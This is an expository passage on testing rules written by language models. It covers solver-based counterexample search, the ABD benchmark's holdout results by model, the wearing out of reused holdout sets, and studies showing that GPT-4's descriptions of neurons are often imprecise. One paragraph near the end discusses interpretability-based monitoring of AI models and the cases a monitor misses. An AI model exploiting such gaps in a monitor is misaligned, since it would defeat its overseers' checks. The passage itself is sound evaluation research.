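The column for every possible world corresponds to a search for counterexamples. A tester can use the solver Z3 to look for any world in which the rule is invalid, instead of drawing worlds at random. A world of ten objects contains 220 facts (ten each for P and Q, and a hundred each for R and S), and the solver can treat all of them as unknowns. This search can expose a rule that fails in only 1% of random worlds, which would take about 300 random draws to catch reliably.

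But the search does not show how likely the failing world is. For T2 it will find a counterexample to any rule that exempts fewer objects than the safe rule, including a planted rule that never fails in the benchmark. A counterexample is a reason for distrust only if it can occur. In a real field, an expert can often judge this. For example, a physicist shown a counterexample in which a pendulum swings 90 degrees to each side knows that this is possible.

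Contrasting cases show which features a rule depends on. To test whether the number of P-neighbors matters, a tester can take a world in which an offender has one P-neighbor and add an R-arrow that gives it two. The object is still an offender under T2, but the exactly-one-neighbor rule no longer exempts it. Random worlds show this less clearly because many features vary at once. However, a contrast can't reveal dependence on a feature nobody thought to vary. Loose scoring can also make a contrast less useful, as in INDUCTION's contrastive task, where a formula only had to get one object wrong in each "no" world.

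A length limit reduces the number of formulas that could fit by luck. In the strict regime of *ABD*, where rules must be valid in every completion, 67% to 97% of rules with fewer than 15 nodes survived the holdout worlds, across the nine models with enough valid answers. For rules with 15 to 29 nodes, the range was 6% to 31%. The safe rule raises the figures for short rules. A limit of 15 nodes would still have accepted Gemini 3's 12-node rule, which failed in all five holdout worlds, and it would reject any sound rule that has to be longer.

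Renaming catches only answers that depend on names, so it is a minimum requirement for a rule.

### How a holdout set wears out

A holdout set gives an unbiased result the first time someone uses it. Suppose a model's rule fails in at least one of five holdout worlds, and its user asks for another rule, then another, until one passes. Bad rules can then get through by luck, as they do in training. If each rule holds in 70% of worlds, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts passes all five is 89%. A rule that passes this way fits the training worlds and the holdout worlds but fails in 30% of new ones.

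Nobody has to look at the holdout cases for this to happen, because the scores alone carry information about them. Here is an extreme example:

1. The correct yes-or-no answers to 100 holdout cases are coin flips, so nobody can predict the next one.
2. An analyst submits 100 random sets of guesses and learns only how many guesses in each set are right.
3. The analyst reverses every set with fewer than 50 right, which brings the average to about 54.
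4. For each case, the analyst takes the answer that most of the 100 sets give.

The combined answers will match about 79 of the 100 correct ones, but the analyst will have learned nothing that helps with a new case.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied this problem in *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, 2015). They generated data in which no feature was related to the labels, then selected features that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both the training and the holdout data. A predictor built from those features scored well above chance on the holdout data but could do no better than chance on new data.

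One remedy puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. When the training and holdout scores are close, the program reports the training score, which the analyst could already calculate. When they are further apart, it reports the holdout score with random noise added, and it does this only a limited number of times. The analyst can then discover that a pattern has failed without learning much about individual holdout cases.

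This works for large holdout sets, but a score based on five worlds is so coarse that adding noise would make it useless. If the worlds are artificial, it is simpler to generate new ones. A user can also test several rules on the same worlds if there are enough worlds. When a user tests 20 rules and keeps any that pass every world, 117 worlds are enough to exclude failure rates above 5% at 95% confidence, compared with 59 for a single rule. The same number is enough if the model writes the rules one at a time, provided that it is told only that the last one failed. If it is shown the worlds in which a rule failed, it can fit the next rule to them, and they become training cases.

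Publishing a holdout set can also make it unreliable. Batzoglou has released the benchmark's files, so developers may include its problems in the training data of future models, deliberately or not. A fair test of those models would need newly generated problems.

### Descriptions of what neurons respond to

Researchers also use language models to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neuron is a small unit of a network that computes a number, called its activation, for each piece of text the network reads. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A typical description, such as "days of the week", is a rule for predicting when the neuron will be active. It too can fit the texts GPT-4 based it on and fail on others.

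The OpenAI team scored each description by asking GPT-4 to predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations on ten texts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Roughly 1,700 descriptions scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of them.

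For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that matched it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these matched the description. After removing faulty and ambiguous sentences, they calculated two figures:

- *Precision* is the share of matching phrases that activated the neuron. The average was 0.64.
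- *Recall* is the share of activating passages that matched the description. The average was 0.50.

One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions still did far better than descriptions paired with random neurons, which scored zero on a measure that combines precision and recall.

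The original scores had a correlation of only −0.1 with the new results, partly because every description in the sample had a high score, so the scores varied little. Huang and colleagues also show that a bad description can get a perfect score, because the original test rarely included the cases most likely to refute it. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of the years it covers, but the test will reveal the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

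The new test may be somewhat harsh because it counted any activation above zero, while the OpenAI team had mainly tried to explain the strongest activations. Some of the missed passages may have activated the neuron only weakly.

Predicting when a neuron is active is also different from explaining what it does. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a certain neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. If the answer stays the same, the neuron may reflect the year without the model using it to produce the answer. Huang and colleagues made such replacements and found little or no evidence that the neurons played the roles their descriptions implied.

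Part of the problem may be that the explanations describe single neurons. When the researchers trained a simple predictor on the activations of one neuron, it scored 0.60 for the neuron with the matching description and 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. Much of the information about a concept seems to be available from many neurons together, so even an accurate description of one neuron would leave most of it out.

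In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found a similar difference between predicting when a unit activates and explaining what its activation does. They tested descriptions on newly written texts and by changing activations inside the model. Descriptions based only on the texts that activate a unit often missed its effect on the model's output. Combining them with evidence about that effect gave the best results on both tests.

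Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, where it often matters what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An imperfect description can help investigators if it suggests something they can test in another way. But if a monitor is the only safeguard, every case its descriptions miss goes unnoticed.

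### Where testing is cheap

*ABD* gives good reason for more optimism about rules written by models. Each model had one attempt, with no solver, feedback or solved problems from the benchmark. Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-Reasoner still produced rules that were valid on all holdout worlds for more than 80% of problems. The table shows how often rules that fit the training worlds were also valid on the holdout worlds, for the nine models that regularly found such rules.

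| Model | Survived all holdout worlds | Needless exemptions per holdout world | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 89.7% | 2.85 | 11.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 86.1% | 2.54 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 83.9% | 2.64 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 71.2% | 2.37 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.0% | 2.45 | 22.0 |
| Grok 4 | 65.3% | 2.32 | 17.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 63.1% | 2.24 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 62.5% | 2.13 | 16.6 |
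| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 1.37 | 65.9 |

The top three models got part of their lead by exempting more objects. In the lenient regime, Grok 4.1 Fast's valid formulas averaged 9.0 nodes, and the safe rule has eight nodes for every default used there, so many of the model's answers were probably the safe rule or something close to it. Its high survival rate is a reason to expect its rules to hold, but not a reason to expect them to be informative. The planted rules show that a rule can both hold and be informative.

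A model that could run the solver would catch most rules that do not fit the training worlds. Brittle rules do fit them, so catching those takes worlds the model did not use to write the rule. The model could not just generate these at random, because without the benchmark's filter the offenders would have no connection to the planted rule, and almost any informative rule would fail. But it could set aside some of the worlds it already has. If it wrote a rule from six worlds and tested it on three others, it would catch a rule that fails in 30% of worlds about two thirds of the time (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66).

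Batzoglou proposes a version in which, whenever a rule fails, the solver returns a counterexample and the model tries again. Older rule-learning programs such as Progol and ILASP could also help, because they search a limited set of rules systematically and can be guaranteed to find one that fits if the set contains one. With either method, the final rule would still need to be tested on new worlds, because it would have been chosen to fit all the earlier ones.

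A rule in checkable form is easy to test, which is the strongest reason for optimism. Once a model has written a formula, the solver can test it on 59 fresh worlds, or 299, and count the needless exemptions at the same time, without querying the model again. A user could request ten rules, discard the ones that fail or exempt too much, and test the one that remains on a batch of worlds set aside for it, all without needing to know how the model arrived at the rule.

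Most explanations are not written in this form. Before a rule in English can be tested, someone has to decide exactly what it covers, which can be hard even for a simple phrase. Huang and colleagues point out that "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. A model can translate the sentence into a program or a formula, but then the tests apply to the translation, and a person still has to check that it means the same as the sentence. Fresh cases may also be slow to obtain. A computer can generate a new world in moments, while a new patient with a rare disease may not appear for months.
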